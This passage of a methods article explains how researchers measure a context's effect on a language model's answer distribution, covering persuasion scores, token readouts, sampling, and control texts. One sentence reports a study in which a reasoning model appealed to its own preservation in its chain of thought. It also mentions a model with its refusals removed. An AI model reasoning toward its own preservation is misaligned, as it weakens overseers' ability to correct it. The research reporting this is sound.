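| law | general rule about nature | 0.983 | 0.030 |
| law | the police | 0.824 | 0.825 |

The model switched completely from medical doctors to holders of a PhD, but the semantic score is close to zero because the two definitions have almost identical embeddings. For "law", the starting sense was mostly the legal profession. Dividing the semantic score by BasicTPS gives the approximate distance from that sense to each of the others, about 0.03 for a law of nature and 1.00 for the police. Most people would probably say the police are closer to the legal profession than a law of nature is.

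A semantic score near zero can mean that the context had almost no effect or that the embedding model gives the answers nearly the same embeddings. BasicTPS distinguishes between these cases, so both scores are worth reporting.

### What moves a film rating

The scores for the 500 official-language questions described earlier were BasicTPS scores, with the false language as the target. They generally agreed with answer flips. This agreement is a useful check for mistakes, but it is weak evidence that BasicTPS measures persuasion, because the score and the greedy answer come from the same probabilities.

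For a more realistic test, Nguyen and colleagues selected 1,000 films from IMDb and had ChatGPT write positive and negative reviews. They gave Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct one to ten reviews of a film and asked for a rating. Films with a prior mean rating above 4.5 got negative reviews and a target of 0, and films with a lower mean got positive reviews and a target of 9.

With only a few reviews, negative reviews scored higher than positive ones. Adding more positive reviews raised their score slightly, while adding more negative ones made little difference, so the gap disappeared. In mixed contexts, a third of the reviews disagreed with the rest. When there were few reviews, mostly positive contexts again scored much lower than mostly negative ones. Llama-3.2 3B and Gemma 7B showed similar patterns.

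Nguyen and colleagues suggest that negative information may be more persuasive than positive information. But the negative and positive reviews were for different films, whose ratings may have started at different distances from their targets. If negative reviews lower one film's rating from 8 to 3, the score is 0.56. If positive reviews raise another film's rating from 4 to 8, the score is 0.44, even though the second rating moved 80% of the way to its target and the first moved only 63%. A fairer comparison would use both kinds of review on films that start in the middle of the scale.

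The lower end of the scale is also uncertain, because the main text describes ratings from 0 to 9 but the prompt in the appendix asks for 1 to 9. A model that followed that prompt could reach the positive target but not the negative one. That limit would lower the scores of negative reviews, so it can't explain why they were higher.

In a second experiment, the researchers scored several reviews together and compared the result with the average of their individual scores. The two were about equal when all the reviews agreed. When the reviews were mixed, the combined score fell less than the average did, which suggests that the dissenting reviews had less influence in a group. For example, if four positive reviews score +0.40 each and two negative ones score −0.40 each, the average is +0.13, but the six together might score +0.25.

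The order of the reviews could explain this. Nguyen and colleagues always put the dissenting reviews in the middle, where a dissenting review had the least influence in their next experiment.

### One bad review among ten

That experiment placed one negative review among nine positive ones and varied only its position, which gave ten contexts per film. For each film, the researchers calculated the median of the ten scores and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from that median. They flagged a position as an outlier if its score was more than three MADs from the median, and applied the same rule to the greedily decoded ratings.

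In all four sizes of Qwen-2.5, the distance-based score was significantly lower when the negative review came first or last than when it was in the middle. The effect was strongest in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters). BasicTPS showed it less clearly, and the decoded ratings did not show it. The pattern also appeared in Llama but was not clear in Gemma 7B. It resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long context.

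It's debatable whether the comparison with decoded ratings was fair, because these are whole numbers, which the outlier rule handles poorly. If at least six of the ten ratings are the same, the MAD is 0, and a rating one point from the median counts as an outlier. If the MAD is 1, a rating has to differ from the median by more than three points to count as one. If the model answers 8 every time, the rule flags nothing, however much the probabilities behind that 8 change.

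TPS can take any value, so the rule can flag very small differences. If nine scores are within 0.001 of 0.300 and the tenth is 0.290, the tenth is an outlier, although its mean rating is only 0.09 points lower. The share of flagged positions therefore shows how often a position stands out, but not how much it changes the rating. Reporting the average change in rating points for each position would have shown that.

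Decoded ratings might also have revealed the effect if Nguyen and colleagues had averaged them over all the films. Suppose putting the negative review first lowers the decoded rating by one point for 100 of the 1,000 films and leaves the others unchanged. The average falls by 0.1 points, which is easy to detect when the same films appear in both conditions. The researchers conclude that decoding alone could not have shown the effect, but they only tested for it film by film.

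### Instructions compared with examples

Social scientists often use language models to label texts, and include the detailed definitions that they would give to human labellers. Nguyen and colleagues used TPS to test whether such definitions bring a model closer to expert judgments. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct placed sentences from British party manifestos on a scale from 1 (extremely left) to 5 (extremely right). The target was the experts' average rating, rounded to a whole number. One context gave a long technical definition of left and right, and the other gave five sentences with the experts' ratings. These are the scores relative to a basic prompt:

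| Context | Sentences | Mean score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 785 social | 0.011 | 0.095 |
| Definition | 3,623 economic | 0.016 | 0.058 |
| Five examples | 785 social | 0.062 | 0.175 |
| Five examples | 3,623 economic | −0.072 | 0.124 |

The score here is the reduction in the model's average distance from the experts' rating, rather than the change in its mean rating, because many of the targets are in the middle of the scale. With distances divided by 4, the largest possible on this scale, the definition reduced the average distance by only 0.04 for social sentences and 0.06 for economic ones. The five examples reduced this scaled distance by 0.25 for social sentences but increased it by 0.29 for economic ones.

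The variances are large compared with the means, so each context moved the model's answers toward the experts' rating on some sentences and away from it on others. Nguyen and colleagues report that all four means differ significantly from zero. But a mean of 0.011 with a variance of 0.095 over 785 sentences has a standard error of 0.011, so that result could easily be due to chance. Their claim would make sense if the printed variances were standard deviations.

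The definition seems more helpful when measured by root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors. On social sentences, it reduced this error from 0.99 to 0.88. Suppose one sentence goes from 3 points off to 2 points off, and another goes from correct to 1 point off. The average distance stays the same, but the sum of the squared errors falls from 9 to 5. The definition may therefore have corrected some large errors while introducing small ones.

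The examples may have worked partly by showing which ratings are common. Four of the five social examples are rated 2 and the other is rated 3. If most of the social sentences are also rated about 2, a model could get closer to the experts' ratings by copying that number, without learning anything about what it means. Nguyen and colleagues used only one random set of examples per topic, so another set could have given quite different results.

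### Targets with more than one answer

A single target doesn't suit questions on which people disagree. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with the full range of answers that people in a country gave to the World Values Survey. Its measure, directional alignment, has the same form as TPS. It is the distance from the model's answers to the human distribution without the added text, minus the distance with it. The paper uses the Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and the total variation distance for the rest.

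A context can push a model past a target like this. If 60% of people say yes, and a context raises the model's probability of yes from 0.40 to 0.80, the distance to the target is 0.20 both before and after. The score is 0, even though the probability rose by 0.40, so Wedgwood and colleagues report the size of the shift separately.

They asked four models 101 questions in 13 combinations of language and country. The baseline was the question in English with no country mentioned. Asking how a person from the country would answer was the most effective prompt for three of the models. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 shifted by 0.261 on average and moved 0.073 closer to the human answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by 0.209, which is 80% as far, but moved only 0.019 closer. When they merely asked the question in the local language, Qwen3-235B shifted by 0.128 and moved 0.034 further from the human answers.

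These scores are small partly because the researchers recorded one answer per prompt instead of an answer distribution, and a single answer can't match a divided population. If 60% of people say yes, a model that switches from no to yes shifts by the maximum of 1, but its distance from the human answers falls only from 0.60 to 0.40.

Wedgwood and colleagues exclude refusals and evasive answers from the distances and report how many questions each model answered. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly higher alignment score than GPT-5.4 (0.075 versus 0.073), but it gave a usable answer only 79.0% of the time, versus 96.7% for GPT-5.4. Excluding Gemini's refusals keeps them from counting as movement toward the target, as they would under the film-rating formula, but it also means the two averages cover different sets of questions.

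## How is the answer distribution obtained from a real model?

The Austrian example starts from known probabilities, but with a real model, researchers have to extract them first. The method that needs the least compute runs the model once per prompt, while the one that needs the most collects hundreds of complete replies. These methods can give different results, even for the top answer, so a context's score depends partly on which method the researcher used.

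### Reading the next token

*System1-Arena* (2026) uses a typical setup to read next-token probabilities from open models. The prompt tells the model to reply with a label only, lists the options as A to D, and stops where the reply would begin. *System1-Arena* then reads the log-probabilities of the tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". For a yes–no question, it reads those of "yes" and "no", including their capitalised forms.

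Capitals and spaces matter because "red", "Red" and the same two words with a space in front are four different tokens. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all four. If a model gives "German" a probability of 0.50 and the version with a space 0.40, counting only the first gives 0.50 instead of 0.90.

Both persuasion-score papers use next-token probabilities. Du and colleagues note that sampling many complete outputs would be more precise but would take a lot of compute. Nguyen and colleagues define their score for answers of any length but use only the next token in their experiments. They warn that this can be noisy when the answer in the context and the model's own answer share a first token.

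For example, suppose a context claims that Charles Lyell wrote *The Origin of Species*, but the distribution over the first token of the answer doesn't change, so "Charles" keeps its probability of 0.8. The probability that "Darwin" comes next falls from 0.95 to 0.10, and "Lyell" gains the difference. The probability of "Charles Darwin" then drops from 0.76 to 0.08, and the other 0.68 moves to the wrong author. Any distance computed from the first-token distribution is still zero.

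Measuring only the next token can also exaggerate a context's effect. If a context leads the model to write "The official language is German" instead of "German", most of the probability moves from "German" to "The". A score computed over the whole vocabulary would show a large shift, even though the answer is the same.

Du and colleagues compared their next-token persuasion scores with text that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model generated. They expected higher scores for contexts that made the model give the context's answer than for contexts that did not change its original answer. The difference was significant for 59% of the 122 open questions but only 34% of the closed ones. The next-token readout may be one reason the difference was often not significant. Another may be that a context can also earn a high persuasion score by strengthening the original answer.

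### When the first token and the written reply disagree

Chat models often start with "Sure" or decline to answer, even when the prompt asks for a letter. To measure how often this matters, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models multiple-choice questions and compared the most likely option at the first token with the option in the written reply. They used a trained classifier to identify the option in each written reply, and it was 99% accurate on opinion questions.

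On 414 questions about public issues, the two disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. These are the results for MMLU, a set of exam questions:

| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy of written replies | Accuracy of first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
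| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

With Mistral 7B v0.1, the two methods gave different answers to 15.1% of the questions, although their accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. Researchers who check only accuracy could therefore miss most of the disagreement.

Refusals explain much, but not all, of the mismatch on opinion questions. Stricter instructions usually reduced the mismatch, whereas an example of the answer format often increased it. When the prompt contained a sample question ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without an example. The model's written replies were spread more evenly across the options. A persuasion score based on first tokens would therefore have exaggerated the example's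 effect on the written replies.

First tokens also tended to be more sensitive than written replies to the order of the options. Wang and colleagues shuffled each opinion question's options ten times and computed the entropy of the ten answers, which is 0 if the model always chooses the same option. With the least strict instruction, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 1.19 for first tokens and 0.41 for written replies. Part of this gap probably comes from refusals, since a model that refuses every time also scores 0. Mixtral showed the opposite pattern, with 0.52 for first tokens and 0.68 for written replies.

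*Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that when the two methods disagree, written answers are more robust to prompt changes than first-token answers. The two were about equally robust in a Mistral-family model, the only one tested whose first-token answers matched its written answers.

These models date from 2023, and the mismatch rates will not apply to newer ones. But researchers can check for the problem by adding up the probabilities of all the labels. Suppose the four labels have a total probability of 0.95 without a context, but only 0.05 with a context that makes replies more conversational. If a researcher rescales the labels to sum to 1, a probability of 0.03 for option A becomes 0.60, which describes only the one reply in 20 that begins with a label.

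One remedy is to write the start of the model's reply, for example "My answer is", and read the next token. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025), a fixed opening consistently improved accuracy. The answers obtained this way matched written answers about as well as those a separate GPT model extracted from free text, with less computation. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes another remedy, which restricts the model to tokens from the listed options. Both remedies make refusals harder or impossible, so neither suits a study of contexts that might cause refusals.

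### What commercial interfaces return

Anyone who runs an open model can read the probability of every token, but commercial interfaces are more limited. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that in late 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. *MORABLES* (2025) confirms this for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but found no way to get log-probabilities from Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1. Availability therefore varied between models from the same company and may change with new releases.

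The 20 most likely tokens are often enough for multiple-choice questions. In *MORABLES*, the answer labels were consistently among GPT-4o's top 20. *Certain but not Probable?* assigns the remaining probability to a single "other" category, so the total is 1.

The limit is a bigger problem for the persuasion score, which depends heavily on answers that start out unlikely. Suppose Tagalog is not in the top 20 without a context, and the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0001. Tagalog's probability is then between 0 and 0.0001. If context A raises it to 0.40, the persuasion score is at least 3.0 nats, but we can't put an upper bound on it. The gain in probability, however, is between 0.3999 and 0.4000.

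### Scoring complete answers

One can compute the probability of each answer on a list by multiplying its token probabilities, as with "Charles Darwin". This distinguishes answers that share a first token. It takes more computation per answer but requires no sampling.

A longer answer's probability is the product of more factors below 1, so it tends to be smaller. Some researchers compensate by averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens, but the result is no longer the probability of the answer. If each token of a three-token answer has probability 0.5, the model produces that answer one time in eight. After averaging, it gets the same score as a one-token answer that the model produces half the time.

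Synonyms can also distort the result. Suppose the list contains only German, Hungarian and Tagalog, and a context taken from a linguistics textbook leads the model to write "Austrian German" 60% of the time. That leaves 0.30 for "German", while the other two answers stay at 0.08 and 0.02. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, so 0.15 of the probability appears to have moved, even though the model has only changed what it calls the language.

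The list therefore needs to cover every possible reply without counting any twice. Nguyen and colleagues define such a list as a prefix-free cover, a concept from Vieira and colleagues. Every reply begins with a string in the cover, and no string in the cover is the beginning of another.

Suppose the answers of interest are "German", "German Sign Language" and "Hungarian". Replies that begin with "German" have a total probability of 0.90, which includes 0.05 for "German Sign Language". Replies that begin with "Hungarian" have 0.08. Simply adding the three probabilities gives 1.03, because the sign language counts twice. A cover separates them:

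| Part of the cover | Probability |
|---|---|
| "German", then the end of the reply | 0.85 |
| "German Sign Language" | 0.05 |
| "Hungarian" | 0.08 |
| All other openings | 0.02 |

The last row stands for many strings, such as "Tagalog" and "Sorry". The end of the reply must count as a symbol, as it does in the first row. Nguyen and colleagues leave this out of their definition, so if taken literally it fails for an empty reply, because no answer on the list can be the beginning of an empty string.

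A model can also produce the same text through different token sequences. It might produce "Hungarian" as one token or as "Hung" followed by "arian", and multiplying the token probabilities for only one of these sequences leaves out the probability of the other. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira et al., 2024) addresses this by using the probability that a reply begins with a given string of characters, however the model divides it into tokens.

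A cover makes the probabilities add up to 1, but the researcher still has to decide which strings mean the same thing. For example, "Austrian German" would fall under "all other openings" unless the researcher moved it.

Even a complete list of candidate answers can make a model look steadier than its written replies are. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) used different training methods to make models less sensitive to a prompt's phrasing. When he scored lists of candidate answers, the results of most methods were statistically indistinguishable for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Scoring lists also narrowed the gap between the best and worst phrasings for all four models he tested.

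Sadrieh points out that list scoring only requires the correct answer to stay slightly more probable than the others, even if the model's opening words, its format or whether it follows the instruction change. Comparing the probabilities of all the listed answers would reveal a shrinking lead, but it would miss the other changes unless the list included replies in other forms.

### Two readouts of one answer

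Sadrieh also compares two ways of measuring how much a model's output distribution differs between phrasings. The prompt readout uses the distribution of the first response token. The label readout averages the model's next-token distributions over each token position in the correct answer, with the correct earlier tokens supplied each time.

The label readout understates the shift because it supplies the correct preceding tokens at every step. Suppose a model starts its answer with "Charles" 90% of the time and "Alfred" 10% of the time under one phrasing, and another phrasing reverses these probabilities. After the readout supplies "Charles", both phrasings give "Darwin" a probability of 0.95 and "Lyell" 0.05. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the phrasings is 0.37 nats at the first token and 0 at the second. The label readout averages the distributions over both positions, which gives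 a divergence of 0.18 nats. For a ten-token answer with identical distributions after the first token, it could fall to 0.04.

In normal use, the model generates the first name itself. Under the second phrasing, the answer usually begins with "Alfred", and the two replies continue to diverge from there. Multiplying the token probabilities preserves this difference, giving "Charles Darwin" a probability of 0.855 under the first phrasing and 0.095 under the second.

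Sadrieh found no significant difference between the two readouts in his experiments. He attributes this to the short answers in his data, for which the first token dominates both measurements. The prompt readout shows only whether the model begins its answers in the same way.

Neither readout reliably predicted how much the scores of generated answers varied on unseen tasks. On training tasks, the rank correlation across training methods between the divergence and this variation was 0.71 for the prompt readout and 0.66 for the label readout. On unseen tasks, the correlations were 0.13 and −0.06.

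### Sampling replies and grouping them by meaning

Sampling works with any chatbot and doesn't require a list of possible answers. The researcher asks the same question many times at temperature 1, sorts the replies by meaning, and uses each group's share of the replies as the estimated probability of that answer. This counts refusals, preambles and unexpected answers as they occur.

Sorting adds a source of error. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) therefore includes the judge, the person or program that interprets each reply, in the definition of an outcome's probability:

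*p*(outcome) = Σ *p*(reply) × *p*(judge assigns that reply to the outcome)

If a judge misreads 5% of the German replies as Hungarian, Hungarian's estimated probability without a context rises from 0.08 to 0.125. The error partly cancels out when the judge makes it equally often with and without the context, but it may not if the context makes replies longer or vaguer.

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) groups answers automatically. Two answers go in the same group if a language model judges that each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be too. "Detroit" entails "Michigan", for example, but "Michigan" doesn't entail "Detroit", so they belong in separate groups. The model is given the answers without the question, so it has little context when each answer is a single word.

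They used this method to study whether some kinds of facts are easier to update than others. Their dataset has 5,689 questions about three kinds of facts:

- Static facts had no edits in Wikidata, a public database.
- Temporal facts had more than one edit.
- Disputable facts came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had reversed one another's changes.

Each question came with two versions of a Wikipedia passage, each supporting a different answer. For static and temporal facts, the researchers made the second version by replacing the original answer with a similar name. They tested three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each.

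### The coherent persuasion score

Marjanović and colleagues wanted to avoid the problems of first tokens, so they replaced the persuasion score with a coherent persuasion score. To compute it, they:

1. sample ten answers without the context and ten with it, and group each set by meaning;
2. average the model's next-token distributions over the tokens of each answer, and then over the answers in each group;
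3. compute the KL divergence between every group from one set and every group from the other, and average the results.

The third step can produce a positive score when the context has no effect. Suppose a model's answers form a German group and a Hungarian group, both with and without the context. The German group's distribution gives 0.9 to the token "German" and 0.1 to "Hungarian", and the Hungarian group's does the reverse. There are four pairs to compare:

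| | German group with context | Hungarian group with context |
|---|---|---|
| German group without context | 0 | 1.76 |
| Hungarian group without context | 1.76 | 0 |

The average is 0.88 nats, almost as high as context A's persuasion score of 0.90, although nothing has changed. With only one group in each set, the score would correctly be 0. With the same ten groups in both sets, 90% of the pairs would compare different answers.

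The average also ignores how many answers each group contains. If the context changed the answers from nine German and one Hungarian to one German and nine Hungarian, the score would still be 0.88. Combining the groups in proportion to their size before computing a single KL divergence would avoid both problems.

The table gives the results for Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2, in that order. "Persuaded" means the model's greedy answer matched the passage only when the passage was in the prompt.

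| Facts | Coherent persuasion score | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 6.87 / 5.86 / 4.16 | 78% / 71% / 61% |
| Temporal | 6.59 / 5.63 / 3.96 | 61% / 52% / 45% |
| Disputable | 5.60 / 4.11 / 3.40 | 64% / 63% / 60% |

Static facts score highest on both measures in all three models. Marjanović and colleagues conclude that the facts people most often need to update are the hardest to update through context. Among temporal facts, those with more edits also tend to score lower, with a correlation of −0.27 for Llama 2.

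The flaw in the score probably did not create this pattern. If the models gave more varied answers about temporal and disputable facts, as the researchers expected, the extra groups would have raised the scores for those facts, but those scores were lower. However, which facts appear hardest to update depends on the measure. Disputable facts have the lowest scores, while temporal facts have the lowest share of persuaded answers. The greedy answers are easier to interpret here.

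It's also doubtful that the passages often overturned an answer the models had already learned. Without a passage, the models answered only 9–13% of the static questions and 7–10% of the temporal ones correctly, so many passages probably supplied an answer the model hadn't learned. The answers in the passages also started out less likely for temporal and disputable facts than for static ones, so the same shift toward the passage's answer might have been enough to change the model's answer about a static fact but not about the others.

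### How many samples are enough

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a distribution. If Tagalog has a probability of 0.02 without the context, there's an 82% chance that it won't appear in ten replies. Its estimated probability is then 0, and the estimated persuasion score is infinite if Tagalog appears even once with the context.

The usual solution is smoothing, which adds a small number to every count. But the result can depend heavily on that number. Suppose ten replies without a context are nine German and one Hungarian, and ten with context A are five German, one Hungarian and four Tagalog:

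| Added to each count | Estimated persuasion score |
|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.38 |

The true score is 0.90. The same counts give a total variation distance of 0.40 without any smoothing, close to the true 0.38.

Total variation distance has a different problem. It always counts chance differences between two samples as movement. If a model has two equally likely answers and the context has no effect, two sets of ten replies will differ by 0.18 on average. With 1,000 replies in each set, the average falls to about 0.02.

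For a single answer, there is a standard formula for how many replies a researcher needs. It assumes a test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a real change 80% of the time. If the answer's probability goes from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of replies needed in each condition is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680 replies with the context and 680 without it. Detecting a rise half that size, from 10% to 12.5%, takes about 2,500 in each condition. Context A's effect on Tagalog is so large that about 15 would be enough. Small studies can therefore find strong effects, but finding no difference in ten or 20 replies is very weak evidence against smaller ones.

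### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes the first token even less informative. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. The researchers forced it to start with less likely tokens, down to the twentieth most likely, which had a probability of about three in ten million, and its accuracy hardly changed. In the version without instruction tuning, accuracy fell from 70% to 55%.

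The answer depends on the reasoning, which can differ each time. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) describes the reasoning as a hidden variable, and the answer distribution as an average over all the reasoning that the model might produce:

*p*(answer) = Σ *p*(reasoning) × *p*(answer after that reasoning)

Suppose context A leads a reasoning model to conclude "German" in 55% of its chains of reasoning, "Tagalog" in 40% and "Hungarian" in 5%. By the end of any one chain, the model is nearly certain of its conclusion, so a researcher who reads the token probabilities there might find 0.99 for Tagalog or 0.99 for German, depending on the chain. The Tagalog result would suggest that the context changed almost everything, and the German result would suggest that it had no effect.

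*System1-Arena* reads the probabilities of the answer labels after the reasoning message of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open reasoning model. To estimate the answer distribution, one would have to repeat this for many reasoning chains and average the probabilities. Sampling 100 answers after the same chain would not help, because all the answers would depend on the same reasoning.

The researcher should average the distributions across chains, separately with and without the context, and then compare the two averages. Comparing each chain without the context to each chain with it, and then averaging the distances, would repeat the mistake in the coherent persuasion score. Two identical sets of chains would get a positive result whenever some chains ended in German and others in Tagalog.

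Suppressing the reasoning takes less compute but measures a different distribution. Without reasoning, a model might give Tagalog a probability of 0.40 after context A. Reasoning might bring up the fact that Austria's neighbours include Germany and lower that probability to 0.03, or it might lead the model to accept the claim. The immediate answer is the right thing to measure for software that turns reasoning off, but it isn't a substitute for the answer after reasoning.

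*Thought Branches* (2025) argues that reading a single chain of reasoning is not enough to understand how a reasoning model reached its answer. The paper instead keeps a chain up to a chosen point, samples many continuations from the model, and compares their outcomes. It found that sentences in which a model appealed to its own preservation had little effect on its final decision, though someone who read only the original chain might have thought them important.

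Resampling whole chains takes the most compute of these methods. If each reply is 2,000 tokens long, detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 2.7 million tokens for one question and one context, while reading the next token takes two runs of the model.

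## How can the effect of what a context says be separated from the effect of adding text?

Almost any text placed before a question changes the answer distribution a little, even if the text is irrelevant. For example, a few sentences about assembling a bookshelf might change the Austrian distribution from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) to (0.84, 0.11, 0.05). This moves 0.06 of the probability and gives a persuasion score of 0.023 nats against the prior. A nonzero score therefore doesn't show that a model used the content of its context.

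Researchers usually separate the two effects by comparing the context with a control context, which is added text with no relevant content, like a placebo in a drug trial. Du and colleagues, for example, compared contexts that name the question's entity with contexts about other entities.

### Why undirected scores do not average out

The table shows two irrelevant texts that push the answer in opposite directions by the same amount:

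| | German | Hungarian | Tagalog | Probability moved | KL from prior | BasicTPS toward Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.010 | +0.04 |
| Text 2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.013 | −0.04 |
| Average score | | | | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0 |

Total variation distance and KL divergence are never negative, so one text's score can't cancel another's. The average score is therefore positive even when no text has relevant content. Averaging over more texts would not remove this noise floor, and sampling error raises it further if the probabilities come from counting replies.

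The signed score averages to zero here, but that depends on the scale. In log-odds, the two changes for Hungarian are +0.45 and −0.74, which average −0.14.

Signed averages can also hide real effects. If an irrelevant paragraph makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) addresses this problem and uses 1,000 synthetic null experiments, which simulate a context that has no effect, to find out how large its statistics would be by chance. One way to build such an experiment is to pool the replies from with and without the context, split them at random into two groups, and compute the score between the groups.

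Shuffled replies reveal only the noise from sampling. Measuring the effect of adding text requires actual control texts.

### Choosing the control

The obvious control is text of the same length as the context, such as random text. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), which studies how worked examples in a prompt change a model's internal states, argues that any such study needs this control. Without it, researchers can't tell the effect of a prompt's content from the effect of its length. The control takes one extra run of the model per question.

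Random text is unlike normal prose, though, and a model may react to its strangeness. *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) therefore used irrelevant passages and fluent noise as controls for a system that adds reference material to a prompt. The irrelevant passages averaged 1,240 tokens and the noise 1,075, compared with 1,113 for the correct material. Any well-formed passage from the collection led to better answers than no context. The study could not establish that the correct passage was better than an irrelevant one, but its interval for the difference included an advantage of nearly half a point on a 0–5 scale.

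A control can also have effects of its own. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model read several proposed solutions to a problem before answering. Its accuracy was 0.119 lower than without them, but solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy by 0.164 (interval 0.091 to 0.241), so the drop with relevant solutions may not mean that they misled the model. Accuracy was 0.045 higher with the relevant solutions than with the unrelated ones, but the interval for that difference, −0.018 to 0.118, includes zero.

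In the control condition, 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. The model had apparently copied some of these answers, so the control measured more than the effect of the prompt's length, which was nearly 19,000 tokens.

The choice of control determines what the comparison isolates. These invented probabilities show how the result for context A could vary:

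| Control | Tagalog with control | Excess of context A |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Sentences about a bookshelf | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| "Tagalog is spoken in the Philippines" | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The shift beyond what the bookshelf text causes still includes the effect of merely mentioning Tagalog. Using the sentence about the Philippines as the comparison removes most of that effect and comes closer to isolating the effect of the claim about Austria.

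Some studies change existing text instead of adding to it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies in a conversation with neutral text, repeated to match their word count. It also tests a short replacement, to separate the effect of removing the content from the effect of shortening the conversation. For smaller edits, *Compared to What?* (2026) uses a paraphrase as the control. If the edit under study changes a tenth of the tokens, another model rewords about a tenth of the original prompt without changing its meaning.

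### A design, step by step

A careful measurement of one context could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the context and the target answer before looking at any results.
2. Write control contexts that match its length, form and position, with the same instructions around them.
3. Write several paraphrases of the context and several versions of the control.
4. Measure the answer distribution for every version with the same question, repeating the measurement if it involves sampling.
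5. Subtract the average control score from the average context score to get the excess.
6. Calculate an interval for the excess from the variation between versions.

With five versions of each, the BasicTPS toward Tagalog might be:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Control | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

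The excess is 0.33, with a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.41 from a standard *t* calculation that allows for unequal variances. Measuring the first version a thousand times would give a very precise figure for that wording but wouldn't show that another wording scores 0.27.

A study of many questions also has to allow for variation between them. *The Illusion of Robustness* resamples its questions with replacement 1,000 times, keeping all the conditions and repeats for each question together, and recalculates the result each time. Treating every reply as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow, because replies to the same question tend to be alike.

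Subtracting the control's score from the context's score works well for BasicTPS because the prior cancels, leaving Tagalog's probability with the context minus its probability with the control. It works less well for undirected scores, which ignore which answers gain or lose probability. If a context moves 0.10 of probability from German to Hungarian and its control moves 0.10 from German to Tagalog, both have a total variation distance of 0.10 from the prior. Subtracting gives zero, although the two distributions are 0.10 apart. A better method is to measure the distance between the answer distributions for each version of the context and each control, and compare it with the distances between pairs of controls.

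### Irrelevant paragraphs and political opinions

Signed scores need controls too, because irrelevant text can push answers consistently in one direction. D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, found an example with the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic and a social scale. Higher scores mean more right-wing on the economic scale and more authoritarian on the social scale.

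The researchers put the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement and asked the model for its opinion in free text. The articles were about six household objects, six kinds of music and six US presidents. They tested each paragraph with every combination of ten phrasings of the question and four additional prompts that pressed the model to take a side, which gave 40 scores per paragraph. They used a statistical model to estimate each paragraph's effect while allowing for variation between prompts.

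The main results come from a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, because the standard version took no clear position in about 35% of its replies. The table gives the reported shifts on the economic scale, and the same shifts after subtracting the average for the six objects:

| Paragraph about | Shift from no context | Excess over objects |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (average of six) | +0.90 | – |
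| Classical music | +1.01 | +0.11 |
| Jazz | +0.07 | −0.83 |
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +4.35 |
| Barack Obama | −1.58 | −2.48 |
| Bill Clinton | −0.07 | −0.97 |

A paragraph about a table moved the model 1.19 points to the right. Paragraphs about a bottle, a cup and a plate had effects of about a point, and all four shifts were statistically significant. D'Avenia and Basile point out that Trump and Hillary Clinton were only about one point apart on this scale in 2016.

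Using paragraphs about household objects as controls changes the interpretation. The paragraph about Bill Clinton seems to have no effect when compared with no context, but it leaves the model about a point further left than a paragraph about an object does. The paragraph about classical music appears to move the model to the right, but only about as much as the object paragraphs do.

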